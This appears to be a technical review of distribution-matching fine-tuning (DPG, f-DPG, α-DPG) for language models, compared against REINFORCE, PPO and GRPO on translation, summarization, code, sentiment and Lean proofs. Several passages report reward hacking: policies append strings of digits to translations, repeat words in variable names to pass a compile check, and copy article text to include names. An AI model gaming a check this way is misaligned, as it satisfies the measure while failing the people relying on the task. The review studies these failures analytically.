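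To test how much the estimate of Z_c matters, Korbak and colleagues also ran a version that replaces Z_c with a constant, a running average over all prompts. They call its gradient biased, which is true for the plain average over prompts, but up to scale it is the correct gradient for an average that weights each prompt by Z_c. This version therefore trains mostly on prompts the base model already handles well. As with the choice of divergence, the weighting matters only because a real policy can't match every target exactly.

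In summarization, the constant version was clearly worse on every metric, and its forward KL began rising again after about 500 of the 1,000 training rounds. It also trailed by a wide margin in translation. In code the two versions were close, especially on compilability. Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the spread of Z_c, whose standard deviation divided by its mean was larger in summarization than in either code task. They give no such figure for translation, but low pass rates allow a large spread. The ratio can't exceed 1.2 when prompts pass 40% of the time on average, as in the compilability task, but it can reach 13 when they pass 0.6% of the time.

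### Numbers as digits

The translation task used 5,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament for training and another 5,000 for evaluation. A translation passed if the French contained the matching digit for every number word from "one" to "nine" in the English. T5 normally translates "two" as "deux", so only 0.6% of its translations passed. Conditional DPG raised the pass rate to about 70% with almost no loss of BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences between a translation and a human reference. Some loss was unavoidable because the reference translations nearly always spell out numbers.

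Forward KL fell by almost half. The real improvement was probably larger, because the estimator underestimates forward KL on prompts whose samples rarely pass. With M samples per prompt, its estimate can't exceed log M (3.5 for 32 samples), and it returns zero when no sample passes, as if the policy matched the target perfectly. If T5's pass rate in ordinary sampling was also 0.6%, the true average at the start was at least log(1/0.006), or 5.1.

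The rule checks that a digit occurs but not where it occurs or what surrounds it, so a text containing every digit from 1 to 9 passes whatever the English sentence is. Korbak and colleagues report that REINFORCE learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation, and that BLEU collapsed. Most of their printed REINFORCE examples are worse than that, with the French breaking off after a few words and digits filling the rest. All five satisfy the rule, compared with four of the five from conditional DPG, one from the constant version and none from KL-penalized PPO, which hardly changed T5.

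The filtered target still allows this exploit, since strings of digits pass the test. They stay rare under the target because T5 almost never generated them. This protection depends on the base model and may be weaker against the errors of a learned reward model.

Conditional DPG also applied the rule where doing so produced poor French. In "one planned in Morocco and one in Turkey", the word "one" stands for a nuclear power plant, and French would not use a numeral there. The trained model wrote "1 planifiée au Maroc, 1 en Turquie". This output satisfies the target's constraint, so a policy closer to the target would make the mistake more often.

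### Names in summaries

The summarization task used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A summary passed if it had at least four named entities, such as people, places and organizations, and all of them appeared in the article. An off-the-shelf program found the entities, and dates and numbers did not count. Korbak and colleagues measured precision, the share of a summary's entities that appear in the article, and recall, the share of entities in a human-written summary that also appear in the model's summary. They scored overall quality with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. They plot these measures over training but do not report what share of summaries met both conditions for passing.

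Conditional DPG was the only method that steadily lowered the forward KL. Its summaries named more entities, and precision, recall and ROUGE-L all rose. Distinct-2 also rose, which means that word pairs were repeated less within a summary. The ROUGE-L gain is surprising because the model never saw the reference summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that T5 had named too few entities, so the rule happened to correct a weakness. For example, T5's summary of an article about the footballer Steven Pienaar gave only his surname and left out the opposing team, while the trained model gave his full name and mentioned Swansea City.

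The rule doesn't test whether a statement that includes a name is true. In one article, Laney Griner, the mother of an internet-famous child and the wife of his father, Justin, started a fundraising campaign. T5 wrongly wrote that the campaign came from Justin's "wife and mother". After training with conditional DPG, the model added Laney Griner's name but kept the error.

With REINFORCE, recall rose because the summaries mentioned very many entities, but precision did not improve and ROUGE-L fell. In the printed examples, the model copies sentences from near the start of the article almost word for word, which is an easy way to include names. It misspells some of them, turning the footballer Pienaar into "Pienanar" and then "Pienar", and a misspelled name can count as one that the article doesn't contain. Copying can also occur with a different reward and a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues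 used a penalty and a reward model trained on human choices, and they described their summarization models as "smart copiers". Their labelers preferred the results even to human-written summaries.

KL-penalized PPO again stayed extremely close to T5. In four of the printed examples, its summary is identical to T5's. Korbak and colleagues generated these summaries with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing one at random, so a small change in the distribution might not change the summary. But the divergence from T5, which they measured on random samples, also stayed almost the same.

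Go and colleagues later used the same summarization task to compare other divergences.

### Python functions

For code, GPT-Neo had to write the body of a function given its signature (its name and arguments), taken from public code on GitHub. Conditional DPG raised the share of functions that compile from about 40% to about 65%. In the PEP8 experiment, GPT-Neo's functions initially averaged about four style violations, and conditional DPG reduced that number. Training on the PEP8 constraint also made more functions compile, because many violations are also syntax errors.

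The baselines met the compilability rule in different ways. REINFORCE produced shorter functions, which have fewer places for an error. KL-penalized PPO produced longer ones with very simple syntax. All nine of its printed functions compile, but seven consist mostly of one repeated word or line, such as a variable name that begins "headers_headers_headers" and continues to the length limit. Variable names can be any length, so repeating a word within one doesn't cause a syntax error. The penalty probably did little to stop this repetition, because once a small model has repeated a word many times, it usually assigns a high probability to another repetition, which then adds little to the KL.

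As PEP8 examples, Korbak and colleagues print six functions that KL-penalized PPO generated for two constructor signatures. None has this kind of repetition, and only one satisfies the style rule. They describe the method as degenerate on code in general, but these examples look more like the output of GPT-Neo before fine-tuning.

### How the study measures forgetting

Korbak and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a dramatic loss of the original model's capabilities beyond the scope of the rule. They looked for it using BLEU in translation, ROUGE-L in summarization, and the number of characters and syntax tree nodes in the functions in code. A syntax tree is the structure of statements and expressions that Python builds when it reads a program. They also compared how often each token appeared in about 10,000 samples. Both versions of DPG stayed close to the original frequencies,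 while REINFORCE and KL-penalized PPO used fewer rare tokens.

These measures easily detect a collapse such as the strings of digits. They are much less useful for assessing abilities the training did not involve, because they all use the task on which the model trained. For instance, T5-small can both translate and summarize, but the study doesn't test whether the model trained on digits can still summarize. ROUGE-L is also hard to interpret as a measure of forgetting here, since adding the right names raises it and could hide a loss elsewhere.

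The code experiments don't measure whether a function works. The compilability test checks syntax without running the body, so a constructor that contains only "self.screen = screen" passes, even though the function never defines "screen". Program length is also an imperfect measure of forgetting. Short functions have fewer chances to go wrong, so GPT-Neo's compilable functions are probably shorter than its average function. A model that matched the filtered target perfectly would then write somewhat shorter functions, and only part of REINFORCE's shortening would count as forgetting. Tree size is a better measure because Korbak and colleagues compute it only for functions that compile. It stayed near its original value under conditional DPG and fell under KL-penalized PPO.

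### The penalty's schedule

KL-penalized PPO failed in opposite ways, changing the model too little in translation and summarization and degenerating on compilability. According to the appendix, every task used the same settings as the GPT-2 experiments, an initial β of 0.2 and a KL target of 6.0. These values and PPO's clipping range of 0.2 match the defaults in the documentation of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation. Korbak and colleagues mention no tuning for individual tasks.

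The formula for the tilted target's pass rate gives the pass rate of a policy that fully maximizes the penalized objective. The table treats every prompt as having the average pass rate.

| Task | Base model passes | KL needed to pass every time | Optimum at β = 0.2 passes | Result of KL-penalized PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.6% | 5.1 | 47% | hardly any change |
| Compilable code | 40% | 0.9 | 99% | repetitive functions |

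For compilable code, the β schedule probably caused the problem. If β had stayed at 0.2, the best policy's code would have compiled 99% of the time at a KL of about 0.9. The controller's target was 6.0, so it would have kept weakening the penalty until the policy drifted that far from GPT-Neo, as in the topic and sentiment tests on GPT-2. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports that large KL values accompanied repetitive reward hacking in PPO with an adaptive β. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20.

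The translation result is harder to attribute to the penalty. Even at β = 0.2, the optimum passes up to 47% of the time, although the figure would be lower if T5's few successes came from a small number of sentences. The controller should also have helped, because with the KL far below 6.0 it lowers β at every update, by up to 2% in Ziegler and colleagues' version and up to 4% in the version from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). Training lasted 1,000 rounds, and at 2% per update, β falls to 0.1 after about 35 updates, at which point the optimum passes 99% of the time.

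A shortage of passing samples does not explain the failure either, because REINFORCE learned from the same reward with the same batch size and learning rate. The remaining possible causes are the parts that only PPO had, such as the value function and the clipping, or a fault in the implementation. The controller may also have overreacted early on. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO's reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. A similar overshoot could have raised β in the translation run, but the controller should have lowered it again once the policy returned to T5. The values of β during training would settle the question, but Korbak and colleagues do not report them.

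Testing a single value of β is a weak test of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, because the choice of β has mattered in other experiments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) found that human ratings were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Its rewards had a different scale, so those values don't carry over to a pass/fail rule. For translation and code, a fairer baseline would have been a few runs at fixed values of β chosen from each task's pass rate.

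## Four divergences fitted to the same target

The comparisons of PPO with DPG changed the target, the divergence and the optimizer together, and the schedule for β distorted several of PPO's results. Go and colleagues avoided these complications with f-DPG, an algorithm that trains a policy toward any target with any f-divergence. They used it to fit the same targets with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon. They tuned the hyperparameters using forward KL and reused them for the other three divergences, which gave forward KL an initial advantage.

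### One gradient formula

Every f-divergence comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(x)·f(π(x)/p(x)).

When the policy matches the target, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. The function f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t·log t gives reverse KL. The function f(t) = ½|1 − t| gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |π(x) − p(x)|. Jensen-Shannon measures how far the policy and the target each lie from their average, m = (π + p)/2. Go and colleagues use KL(π‖m) + KL(p‖m), which is twice the usual definition.

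The chain rule gives the gradient for all of them:

∇D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(x)·f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇π(x)/p(x) = E_π[f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇log π(x)].

The two factors of p(x) cancel, and the sum becomes an average over the policy's own samples, as in the DPG gradient. To lower the divergence, the algorithm steps against this gradient, so each sampled text has the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)). The pseudocode in the paper has the opposite sign, which would raise the divergence. For texts that the target excludes, the ratio π(x)/p(x) is infinite, so the formula uses the limiting value of f′, which is finite for all of these divergences except reverse KL.

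For reverse KL and a tilted target, the pseudo-reward equals the KL-penalized reward divided by β, plus a constant. The reverse-KL runs on tilted targets are therefore KL-penalized RL with a plain policy gradient. Go and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results apply to the KL-penalized objective but don't show what PPO's clipping or value function would have changed.

The table shifts each pseudo-reward by a constant, as DPG's baseline does, so that it is zero where the policy and the target agree.

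| Divergence | Shifted pseudo-reward | p/π = 0 | p/π = 0.01 | p/π = 1 | p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −∞ | −4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Total variation | ½ if p > π, −½ if p < π | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(½ + ½·p/π) | −0.69 | −0.68 | 0 | 3.92 |

How much a text influences training also depends on how often the policy produces it. Suppose that one group of texts should make up 10% of the output but makes up only 0.1%, and that another group has these shares reversed. A batch of 1,000 samples then contains about one text from the missing group and 100 from the excess group, with these total weights:

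| Divergence | One missing text | 100 excess texts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −99 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −461 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −50 |
| Jensen-Shannon | +3.9 | −68 |

Forward KL gives both groups the same total weight, but it puts all the missing group's weight on a single text, and more than a third of such batches would contain no text from that group. The other divergences mostly make the excess texts rarer. The excess group has about 100 times the weight of the missing group under reverse KL and total variation, and about 17 times under Jensen-Shannon.

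For texts the policy overproduces, Jensen-Shannon's pseudo-reward behaves like forward KL's and never falls below −0.69. For texts the policy underproduces, it grows only logarithmically, like reverse KL's. It therefore avoids both the huge positive weights of forward KL and the huge negative weights of reverse KL. Total variation limits the weights even more strictly. On a filtered target, it works like REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward, except that it penalizes a passing text once the policy assigns it more probability than the target does.

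### Sentiment at β = 0.1

The first task was to make the smallest GPT-2 write positive texts of up to 40 tokens. A classifier gave each text a probability φ(x) of being positive, and the reward was log φ(x). With β = 0.1, the tilted target is proportional to a(x)·φ(x)¹⁰, so a text with φ = 0.5 gets about a thousandth of the weight it would have with φ = 1.

Reverse KL reached the highest average φ, but it also had the lowest entropy and moved furthest from GPT-2. It was by far the best at reducing reverse KL but failed to reduce the other three divergences. The other methods reduced all four, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall. Go and colleagues also computed the perplexity of the generated texts with a separate model, Distil-GPT-2. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to that model, which is a rough measure of fluency.

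| Divergence minimized | Entropy per text | Self-BLEU-5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Training with reverse KL produced less varied text, as measured by both entropy and Self-BLEU. This is better evidence than the earlier PPO experiments that the objective itself can reduce variety, because β was fixed and no controller pushed the policy away from GPT-2. Matching the target requires some loss of entropy, since the target favors positive texts. But training with reverse KL did not reduce forward KL, which suggests that the policy also gave too little probability to some texts that are likely under the target.

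The printed samples favor reverse KL. All six of its texts have a φ of 1.00, while three of the six from Jensen-Shannon have a φ of 0.06 or less. Raising 0.06 to the tenth power gives less than one trillionth, so a policy that matched the target would almost never write such texts. Six samples are too few to estimate a rate, but the pseudo-rewards explain how a policy trained with Jensen-Shannon could write them. At the start of training, reverse KL gives a text with φ = 0.01 a pseudo-reward 46 lower than one with φ = 1. Under Jensen-Shannon, a text's pseudo-reward can be at most 0.69 lower than that of a text that already has the right probability. For someone who mainly needs positive texts, KL-penalized RL would be the better choice here, even though it does worse on three of the four divergences.

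Go and colleagues repeated the task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The average φ rose steadily with size for every divergence, and the order of the divergences generally stayed the same for both reward and entropy. The differences are therefore not peculiar to the smallest GPT-2, and the researchers expect their findings to hold for still larger models. But the experiment covers only one task, and its largest model is small by current standards. Each target was also a reweighted version of the model being trained, so larger models had more complex targets to match. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more capacity makes the choice of divergence less important.

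### Four required words

In each of the next tasks, the text had to contain a given word ("amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks"). The most common of these appeared in one in 1,000 of GPT-2's texts, and the rarest in eight in a million. Go and colleagues tried both a filtered target and a tilted target for each word, but used reverse KL only with the tilted targets.

Every method moved closer to the target, but forward KL did worst, even when distance was measured by forward KL. Averaged over the words, texts from the forward KL policy passed 45% of the time, compared with 60% for total variation, 66% for Jensen-Shannon and 60% for reverse KL. If β was 0.1, as in the sentiment task, a policy that matched the tilted targets perfectly would pass about 65% of the time, from 96% for "amazing" to 15% for "Wikileaks". The other three methods would then have been close to the 65% rate,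 and forward KL well below it.

Lower entropy did not mean less varied text in these tasks. Reverse KL tended to have the lowest entropy, but its Self-BLEU-5 was 0.66, the same as forward KL's, and repetition within texts was almost identical for all four methods. Forward KL's texts had a perplexity of 91, compared with about 80 for the others, so some of its extra entropy may have been noise, but the perplexity results vary too widely to be sure.

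Go and colleagues suggest that forward KL did badly because its pseudo-rewards vary so much. On the filtered target for "amazing", a passing text starts with a pseudo-reward of 1,000 under forward KL and about 6 under Jensen-Shannon. However, large pseudo-rewards are not a problem in themselves. At the start of training, p/π has one value for all passing texts and another for all failing texts. So once the algorithm subtracts the average pseudo-reward, every divergence that works with the target updates the policy in the same direction, and only the scale differs. The optimizer, Adam, largely cancels such differences by dividing each step by the typical size of recent gradients.

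Forward KL's disadvantage must therefore arise later, when the policy underproduces some passing texts more than others and a single rare text can dominate a batch. Adam may add to the problem. As the policy learns to use "amazing", a typical passing text's weight under forward KL falls from about 1,000 toward 1. Adam's running average still includes the large early gradients, so Adam may keep taking small steps long after the gradients have shrunk. This effect should be weaker under Jensen-Shannon because the weights change much less.

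In an ablation on "amazing", larger batches reduced forward KL's variance, but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences at a batch size of 2,048. Variance could still be the explanation, because the main runs used batches of 258, and averaging over eight times as many samples reduces noise only by a factor of about 2.8. Errors in the partition function were not responsible for forward KL's worse performance, since the estimates of Z converged to the true value and training with the true value made no significant difference.

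### Debiasing, summaries and code

Go and colleagues then returned to the generated biographies with a target in which half are about women and all mention science. Forward KL again did worst. Reverse KL fitted the target best and came closest to having every biography mention science, apparently with some loss of entropy. Here reverse KL, the divergence that corresponds to KL-penalized RL, did best even on a target that specifies proportions, the kind DPG was originally designed for.

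A second debiasing task concerned regard, a classifier's score for how favorably a text portrays a group. GPT-2's texts scored 0.385 on average when the prompt mentioned Muslims and 0.568 when it mentioned Christians. Go and colleagues set 0.568 as the target average for the prompts that mentioned Muslims. On average across the methods, the score for Muslims rose from 68% to 80% of the score for Christians.

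The policy trained with total variation converged less well than the others on this task because GPT-2 was already close to the target. Under total variation, a text that is 1% too rare gets a pseudo-reward of +½, and one that is 1% too common gets −½. Under the other divergences, the shifted pseudo-rewards are at most about 0.01 in size. Total variation's updates therefore stay noisy near the target, while those of the other divergences become less noisy.

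Jensen-Shannon also did better than forward KL on the summarization and compilable-code tasks from the study of conditional DPG. These tasks had filtered targets, so the experiments did not include reverse KL. DPG with forward KL had already beaten PPO on both tasks, and the new results suggest that it could have done better still with a different divergence.

### A target the policy can represent

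Divergences can give different results because their optimal policies differ or because training takes a different path. To separate these causes, Go and colleagues started from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture, so the policy can represent this target exactly, and all four divergences have the same optimum.

Averaged over three runs, policies trained with reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon moved quickly toward the target. The policy trained with forward KL moved much more slowly and even got further from the target in total variation. Forward KL can therefore give poor results even when the policy can represent the target. With reverse KL, the policy lost a lot of entropy at first, then recovered it and converged to the target. The initial loss came from the path that training took, and a policy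 with enough capacity could correct it.

Go and colleagues infer that limited capacity caused the lasting loss of variety in the sentiment task. That is plausible, but the training schedules also differed. The film-review experiment ran for 8,000 epochs with small batches, and the sentiment task ran for 1,000 with large ones. If each epoch was one update, both policies were trained on about two million texts, but the film-review policy had eight times as many updates in which to recover variety. A longer sentiment run would have tested whether the sentiment policy's low entropy was permanent.

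They also tested GPT-2's ability to summarize news articles followed by "TL;DR:", which fine-tuning on film reviews had damaged. Training toward the original GPT-2's distribution restored much of this ability, even though the training texts included no news articles or summaries. This shows that distribution matching can restore an ability the target model already has, but not that a policy trained toward a new constraint will keep its abilities.

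Later theory supports the distinction between capacity and the path of training. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, study distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token. They show that close to the teacher, all standard f-divergences give the same gradient up to a constant factor, so the choice matters only when the student starts far away or cannot match the teacher. They also prove that when training with forward KL has converged,

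average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL.

The student therefore ends with more entropy than the teacher unless it matches the teacher exactly. The proof holds for any network with the softmax output layer that language models use. In a small model built for the analysis, a student trained with reverse KL usually ended with less entropy than the teacher, but it ended with more when the task was much too hard for it. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The choice of divergence had two to three times as much effect as whether the training texts came from the student or the teacher.

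This result makes forward KL's high entropy less attractive, because not all of it can count as preserved variety. Any entropy above the target's comes from an imperfect fit, and a policy can produce it by generating texts that are improbable under the target.

### Later comparisons

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) compared four divergences on a newer model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its targets set the shares of five categories, such as the language of an answer, but not the probabilities of individual texts. The experiments used GRPO to minimize forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence or the squared difference between the target and actual shares.

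In one experiment, the model had to spread its responses over five correct answers, such as the names of the oceans, in set proportions. Forward KL came closest to the target on every measure, for every target and whether or not the prompt listed the options. This is the opposite of its performance on GPT-2, perhaps because its weights were limited here. The algorithm estimates each category's share by counting answers in a group of 32, so any category that appears has an estimated share of at least 1/32. If its target share is 1/5, its forward-KL weight can't exceed 6.4, whereas a text with "amazing" started with a weight of 1,000 in the GPT-2 experiments. The result fits the idea that extreme weights were forward KL's main problem, although the models, targets and optimizers also differed.

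The order changed again when Kulkarni and colleagues added a reward for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Reverse KL then had the best fit in five of six combinations of dataset and target, though on one of the mathematics targets the differences were too small to rank. Its advantage over the squared difference was largest when the target excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest programming languages. The study does not establish why the order changed. Matching a target also lowered accuracy, with typical scores 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points below those of models trained on correctness alone.

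Some of these targets gave two categories a share of zero, which rules out reverse KL, just as a filtered target does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also discusses this problem. Kulkarni and colleagues avoided it by replacing each zero with a small positive number. The same change turns a filtered target into a tilted one. For example, multiplying the probability of failing texts by 0.000045 instead of zero gives the tilted target for a pass/fail reward at β = 0.1.

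Distillation offers another way to test the variance explanation. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so training can compute the divergence at each position exactly, without relying on a rare sample with a huge weight. If sampling noise were forward KL's only weakness, it should do well here, but the results are mixed:

- *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recent news and the use of software tools. Forward KL reached 38% accuracy on the news and 66% on the tools, compared with 11% and 56% for reverse KL.
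- *CRISP* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason more briefly. Forward KL made its answers grow toward the 30,000-token limit, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to 5.7%. With reverse KL it was 95.7%. Jensen-Shannon was also stable but shortened the answers slightly less.
- *DOPD* (2026) found that Jensen-Shannon did better than either KL, and noted that some earlier work had found otherwise.
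- *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) also chose Jensen-Shannon, for a model that handles images as well as text. Reverse KL had very large gradients early on and its reward soon deteriorated, while forward KL was steadier but improved the reward less.

These experiments match a teacher token by token, so they do not replicate f-DPG. But they show that the ranking of the two KL divergences can reverse from one task to another even without f-DPG's sampling noise. *The Choice of Divergence* also compares f-divergences, but as penalties for diverging from the base model.

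### Jensen-Shannon as a default

Go and colleagues call Jensen-Shannon a reasonable default. They plotted reward against entropy for the sentiment, word and gender tasks, and no other divergence beat Jensen-Shannon on both measures in any task. Reverse KL was usually at the high-reward, low-entropy end of the plots, and forward KL was usually at the opposite end.

Being on this frontier is fairly weak evidence in a policy's favor. Each plot compares at most four policies, and the one with the highest reward and the one with the highest entropy are on the frontier automatically, barring ties. Entropy also counts in a policy's favor even when it comes from texts outside the target. The word tasks are stronger evidence for Jensen-Shannon, because it had the highest pass rate there and its texts were about as varied as the others.

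For a filtered target, Jensen-Shannon is a sensible first choice. Reverse KL can't be used without changing the target, forward KL was consistently worse in Go and colleagues' experiments, and total variation is noisy near the optimum. But Jensen-Shannon does not enforce the test strictly. If 1% of a policy's texts fail and the rest have the right proportions, the failures add only about 0.007 to the divergence, compared with 0.010 under forward KL.

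The case for Jensen-Shannon is weaker for a tilted target, where reverse KL is available and gave the highest reward on sentiment. The compromise it offers may also depend on how long training lasts. Zucchet and Linderman varied the divergence gradually from forward to reverse KL, with Jensen-Shannon in between. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly across this range, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at one point in the range. A divergence that gives intermediate entropy in a short run may therefore give entropy close to that of forward or reverse KL in a long one.

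## Theorem proving with a 7-billion-parameter model

Go and colleagues tested f-DPG on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) applied the same algorithm to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and this yes/no test defines the filtered target.

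The base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, had already been trained on Lean code. Kruszewski and colleagues took about 10,000 solvable problems from a public collection and held out 200 of them for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 512 attempted proofs, four for each of 128 problems.

Their main baseline was a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. They ran it without a KL penalty and with one at β = 0.1. They also tried pass@k training, which rewards solving a problem at least once in k attempts, and a method that gives a rank bonus to proofs the policy rarely produces. The remaining baselines, ReMax, RLOO and GPG, are policy-gradient algorithms that, like GRPO, have no value function.

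### A dial from forward to reverse KL

The α-divergences are f-divergences with one adjustable number. As α approaches 0 the divergence becomes forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL. The resulting algorithm, α-DPG, gives each attempt x the pseudo-reward

((p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

At α = 0 this is p/π − 1, the weight that DPG uses with a baseline. As α approaches 1, it approaches log(p/π), the weight for reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α), which leaves these values before any clipping:

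| α | Rejected (p/π = 0) | p/π = 0.01 | p/π = 1 | p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.90 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | −1 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

A rejected attempt gets −1 whatever α is, so the dial only changes how the algorithm treats accepted proofs. At α = 0.5, a valid proof that the policy produces a hundred times too often fares almost as badly as an invalid one. At α = 0.999, every valid proof gets roughly zero, however common it is. The algorithm then distinguishes only between valid and invalid proofs, as REINFORCE does with a pass/fail reward. (At α = 0, drawing all the samples from the base model would give rejection-sampling fine-tuning.)

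Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the split of forward KL into a cost of failing and a cost of wrong proportions holds, in adjusted form, for every α between 0 and 1. With s again the share of attempts that pass and π_pass the policy's distribution over them,

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − s^α)/(α(1 − α)) + s^α·D_α(π_pass‖p).

Suppose a policy that produces correct proofs in the right proportions could raise its pass rate from 70% to 75% by giving up all but one of 10²⁰ equally probable proofs. At α = 0.999, the higher pass rate reduces the divergence by 50 and losing the other proofs adds only about 34, so the total falls. At α = 0, the higher pass rate reduces the divergence by only 0.07, and losing the other proofs makes it infinite.

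### Clipping at 10

Low values of α again produce the very large weights that caused problems for forward KL on GPT-2. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a valid proof starts with a pseudo-reward of 999 at α = 0. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore cap pseudo-rewards at 10, and report that training without the cap is unstable when α is about 0.5 or less. Khalifa and colleagues' selective updates to the sampler would also have limited the noise, but require a second copy of the model in memory.

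The cap changes the objective. At α = 0, it affects any proof that the policy produces less than 1/11 as often as the target distribution does, so training does less to recover rare proofs than it would with true forward KL. At α = 0.5, the cap affects only proofs that the policy produces less than 1/121 as often as the target does.

Whether the cap has any effect also depends on how training estimates Z. Kruszewski and colleagues compared computing it in advance from 128 base-model samples per problem with computing it during training from the four current attempts. They found no clear difference and favored using the four attempts, which requires no extra samples. But if those four attempts are also the ones being weighted, their ratios p/π average exactly 1 whenever any of them passes. With only four attempts, no ratio can then exceed 4 and no pseudo-reward can exceed 3, so the cap of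 10 never applies.

### Accuracy and coverage

The table shows the results on the 200 test problems. Premise entropy measures how widely a model's attempts spread over the lemmas and theorems they cite.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
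| Rank bonus | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) by almost 15 points, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts per problem. α-DPG with α = 0.25 had the best coverage and also improved pass@1 by about seven points. With α = 0.999, it slightly beat GRPO on both measures and was about equal to GPG. Coverage is useful in theorem proving because the checker identifies valid proofs automatically, so a low α is better for someone who can run hundreds of attempts, while a high α or GPG is better for someone who can run only one.

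The differences in coverage are small. Each problem is worth half a percentage point, so the model trained with α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the base model, three more than GRPO with a penalty and two more than pass@k training. In the appendix, coverage differs by nine problems between α = 0.96 (86.0%) and α = 0.97 (81.5%), although these two settings should behave almost identically. A gap of two or three problems is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The trend across 13 values of α is more convincing, with coverage of at least 86.0% for every value up to 0.9 and at most 83.5% for every value from 0.97 upward.

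Kruszewski and colleagues emphasize that most α-DPG models lie on or near the Pareto frontier, where no other model is better on both pass@1 and pass@256. But they tested 13 settings of α and only one setting of most baselines, which gave α-DPG many more chances to reach the frontier. The models trained with pass@k training and the rank bonus may also have been undertrained. These two methods used 32 attempts on each of 16 problems per step, so in 200 steps they covered at most 3,200 training problems, about a third of the set. The other methods went through the set two to three times. Pass@k training also used half the learning rate, which may help explain why it barely changed pass@1.

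Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model, and they leave code generation and larger models to future work. They warn that p/π can become noisy for long texts at the numerical precision common in training, and they used a more precise format for α-DPG. In their ethics statement, they say that weaker adherence to the checker does little harm in theorem proving but could be more worrying when the aim is to enforce a policy on a model's behavior.

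### Problems the models could no longer solve

Kruszewski and colleagues grouped the test problems by how often a model solved them in 256 attempts. For the base model, 64 problems were easy (solved at least 80% of the time), 64 were medium (20% to 80%), 45 were hard (less than 20%, but at least once) and 27 were unsolved. Training at α = 0.999 moved 53 of the 64 medium problems into the easy group. But 16 problems that the base model had solved became unsolved, 14 of them from the hard group, while six unsolved problems became solved.

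At α = 0.25, three problems became unsolved and seven became solvable. GRPO with β = 0.1 also lost three. Kruszewski and colleagues report that GRPO without a penalty lost 24, but that count conflicts with their table. Losing 24 would leave 49 problems unsolved, a coverage of 75.5%, while the table gives 81.0%, or 38 unsolved. GPG lost 14 and RLOO lost 15, so the true count for GRPO without a penalty is probably close to the 16 lost at α = 0.999.

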